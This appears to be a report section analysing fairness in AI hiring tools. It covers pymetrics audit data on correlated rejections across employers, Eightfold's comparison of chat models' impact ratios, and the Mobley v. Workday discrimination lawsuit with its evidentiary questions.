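Pymetrics had let outsiders examine its models before. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson (not the Wilson who ran the name experiment with Caliskan), Ghosh and colleagues reported on a cooperative audit. According to Bommasani and colleagues, that team inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics funded the study, and two of its authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also wrote the company's report on its pooled selection rates.

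Both results can be true. The later study covered 555 models, and if one model in ten caused adverse impact, a random selection of seven would include none of those models 48% of the time. The earlier audit also examined how pymetrics built its models, not how they affected real applicants. A model may recommend equal shares of each group in the data used to adjust it but unequal shares of each group among later applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not determine whether this caused the disparities they found.

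Evidence that a vendor tried to make its models fair, even from outside researchers, doesn't replace the selection rates for an employer's own jobs. This is true even if everyone acted in good faith.

### Rejection from every position

The records also show what happened to people who applied for several positions. If each position decides independently, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is

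(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the k positions. Three positions that each recommend half of their applicants would all reject 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of people. If the three use the same model on the same game results, they reject 50%, because the first rejection guarantees the other two.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated this independence baseline from the selection rates of the positions people had applied for. At every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position than the baseline predicted. The software rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would be 3% and 0.02%.

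The 4% figure is the one in the paper's abstract, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it represents about 3,600 of 35,712 people. The paper also counts positions rather than employers, and some of a person's applications may have gone to the same employer.

Several features of the software link an applicant's results across applications. It stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone repeatedly. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. Employers also shared 42 models, but few applicants were scored by the same model twice. Most of the excess must therefore come from different models that score the same games in similar ways.

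The people who apply most often are not typical, though. Someone who gets a job after two applications usually stops applying, so those who reach a tenth application include many whom employers have already turned down. To avoid this selection effect, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

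The researchers then limited each person to a more plausible set of jobs, those that shared applicants with the jobs the person had applied to. Each person had to apply to 25 models before the share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The decisions were therefore correlated even after the researchers removed the effect of who keeps applying.

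### Kline's data as a comparison

Some correlation between rejections doesn't indicate a fault. If an applicant can't do a certain kind of work, competent recruiters should all reject them for it, even if they share no software. The independence baseline counts this agreement as excess rejection, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability to help them tell good reasons for rejection from bad ones.

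Bommasani and colleagues looked for a comparison in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, treating fictitious applications with the same name and personal details as coming from one applicant. Among the 318 "applicants" with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers had decided independently. Among the 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%. Across all applicants, regardless of how many applications they had, the results were statistically consistent with independent decisions (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

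The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their resumes to be about equally appealing. Their fictitious applicants, unlike real ones, therefore had few lasting strengths or weaknesses that many employers could agree on. A better comparison would follow real people as they applied to employers that share no vendor, but no such dataset seems to be available.

### Why one employer's audit can't detect it

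Suppose employers X and Y receive applications from the same 100 people and each rejects 40. About 16 people get two rejections if the employers' decisions are independent, but 40 do if the employers share a model. In both cases, X's records show 60 people recommended and 40 rejected, with the same impact ratios, so an auditor who has only those records can't tell which case applies.

Pooling the two employers' records doesn't help if the auditor counts applications, because there are 200 applications and 80 rejections either way. The auditor needs an identifier that links each person's applications. Vendors often have one, and pymetrics did, but New York's formulas don't use it.

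The harm might not follow demographic lines. A model shared by many employers could reject the same people at all of them and still have impact ratios of 1. Discrimination law protects people as members of groups, so it offers little help to someone whom every employer rejects because of the same poor result on an assessment game.

### What applies to embedding rankers

These records come from one vendor and cover games, not resumes. Race is missing for 60% of applicants, and the study doesn't show whether those who left it out had different results. Nobody measured how well the applicants recommended by the software did the job, or how well the others would have done. The study applies a US standard to applicants from around the world, including many in India and Britain.

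Some of the lessons still apply because they don't depend on how the scores are produced. Pooling can hide adverse impact for an embedding ranker as it does for games, since the calculation uses only selection rates. Whatever the tool, a single employer's records can't show whether other employers repeatedly rejected the same applicant. The study also shows that large disparities can arise even when the input contains no names, so removing names from resumes doesn't guarantee equal selection rates.

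We need new data to learn how large the disparities would be, which groups they would affect, and how strongly outcomes would correlate between employers. An embedding ranker compares a resume with a different job description each time and ranks it against different competitors, which should make the outcomes vary more than pymetrics scores do. But two vendors can build on the same public embedding model. A resume that this model represents badly could then do badly with both, and even one vendor's complete records would show only part of the pattern.

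Researchers would also need to measure it differently. If ten employers each shortlist 5% of applicants independently, 60% of applicants are rejected by all ten (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), so an excess of such rejections would be hard to notice. Counting the applicants on several shortlists would be more informative. Under independence, only about one applicant in 1,000 would be on four or more, and a much higher figure would mean that employers kept choosing the same few resumes. If all ten employers chose the same people, the figure would be one in 20.

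### Eightfold's comparison with chat models

Eightfold AI, whose published audits cover resume matching, has also used real candidates to compare its product with general-purpose models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors all work for Eightfold, used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers removed names and other personal details from the resumes. Nine chat models and Eightfold's Match Score, which the company trained on hiring data, then rated how well each candidate fitted the job.

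The table gives the lowest impact ratio for any group, with the median score as the cutoff. Accuracy is the AUROC for predicting success, which means an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
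| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a purpose-built model can be both more accurate and fairer, and they warn employers against relying on off-the-shelf models without safeguards. The claim about purpose-built models is also a sales argument, and the evidence for it has problems.

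Recruiters at Eightfold's customers decided which candidates succeeded. If they saw the Match Score before deciding, some candidates succeeded partly because of it, and the comparison counts that influence as accuracy. The paper doesn't report whether they saw it.

**The sample.** Several of Match Score's figures match BABL AI's 2025 audit, which covered more than 20 million applications. Both documents give a rate of 59.9% for men and ratios of 0.957 for Asian candidates and 0.907 for Asian women. A sample of 10,000 would be very unlikely to reproduce all three to the last digit. The Match Score results may therefore come from the full audit, in which case the paper does not compare the models on the same candidates. (The rate for women is 64.2% in the paper and 62.4% in the audit, so one of them probably has two digits swapped.)

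GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.96, so the low ratios do not show a penalty for Black candidates relative to White ones. Its selection rate was highest for Asian candidates, at 76.6%, and lowest for Native American candidates, at 59.3%. The ratio of those two rates is 0.774, with a margin of error of ±0.071, so the true value could be above 0.8. The paper attributes the differences to bias inherent in the chat models, but it doesn't report how often each group's candidates succeeded, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o overrated Asian candidates or correctly predicted that more of them would get interviews.

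None of the nine models was an embedding model, and all are now old. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that deleting names doesn't make different models treat groups alike. Although the chat models all received the same redacted resumes, their lowest ratios by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

### What Mobley v. Workday alleges

The largest set of records may come from a court case. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools without getting an offer. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), relaying a Reuters report, writes in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the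 plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

The plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools have an adverse impact by race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, so the software learns to favor applicants who resemble current employees. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, does a similar job to an embedding ranker. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the feature as extracting skills from the job posting and the application, then reporting the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The order doesn't specify whether the feature uses embeddings. The other two features are Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job,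 and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Workday told the court that the component in question only connects employers to other companies' products. Even if the plaintiffs are right about the integration, the disparities in the pymetrics records wouldn't show that Workday's own resume matching produces similar disparities.

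### Where the case stands

In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the adverse-impact claims proceed, as Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports. Workday wasn't Mobley's prospective employer, so the case relies on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent by taking over part of their hiring. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. That decision required only plausible allegations of a common policy, not proof that the policy did harm. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday.

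The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which would leave applicants to sue individually. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

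Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. It also says that employers turn on and configure the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages.

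Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That is a good reason not to treat a rejection as proof that software caused it. But it provides little evidence about whether the features make rejection more likely, because the people who joined the case are mostly those whom employers turned down. Testing that would require comparing all applicants at both kinds of employer.

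A long run of rejections doesn't by itself show bias, even when it would be unlikely at average offer rates. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6% of applications. If each of a person's 100 applications independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of receiving none would be about 1 in 2,700. But an applicant's chances may be far below average at every employer, for good or bad reasons, and with so many applicants, some will have very long runs of rejections by luck.

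### What court disclosure could reveal

Workday's records could help the plaintiffs prove a disparity and trace it to a particular feature if, for every application, the records include the score, the job posting, the features the employer had enabled and the recruiter's decision.

With those records, an expert could calculate an impact ratio for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues did, and could do so at the actual cutoff. Linking each person's applications would show whether the same people got low scores at many employers. The expert could also use records of which resumes recruiters opened to test the claim that people, not software, make the decisions. If recruiters almost never open applications marked "low", the label works as a rejection.

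The dates when employers enabled a feature would be especially useful. Suppose one employer advanced 20% of its older applicants and 25% of its younger ones before it turned on Candidate Skills Match, and 14% and 24% afterwards. Its impact ratio would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.58. If the ratio did not fall over the same period at similar employers that never enabled the feature, the feature would be a likely cause. This would be stronger evidence than a comparison between different employers alone, because it also compares each employer with its own earlier results.

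An expert with access to the software could go further and rescore the same resumes with Morehouse replaced by a comparable college, or with the graduation year removed. Researchers have so far had to run such tests on pipelines they built themselves. Here an expert could run them on the product itself, if Workday still has the versions it used at the time.

The missing ages are a serious obstacle. An expert could estimate age from graduation years, but many older applicants omit them, and these applicants may score differently from older applicants who include them. The 15,000 people in the collective can state their ages, but they are all at least 40, so there is no younger group for comparison.
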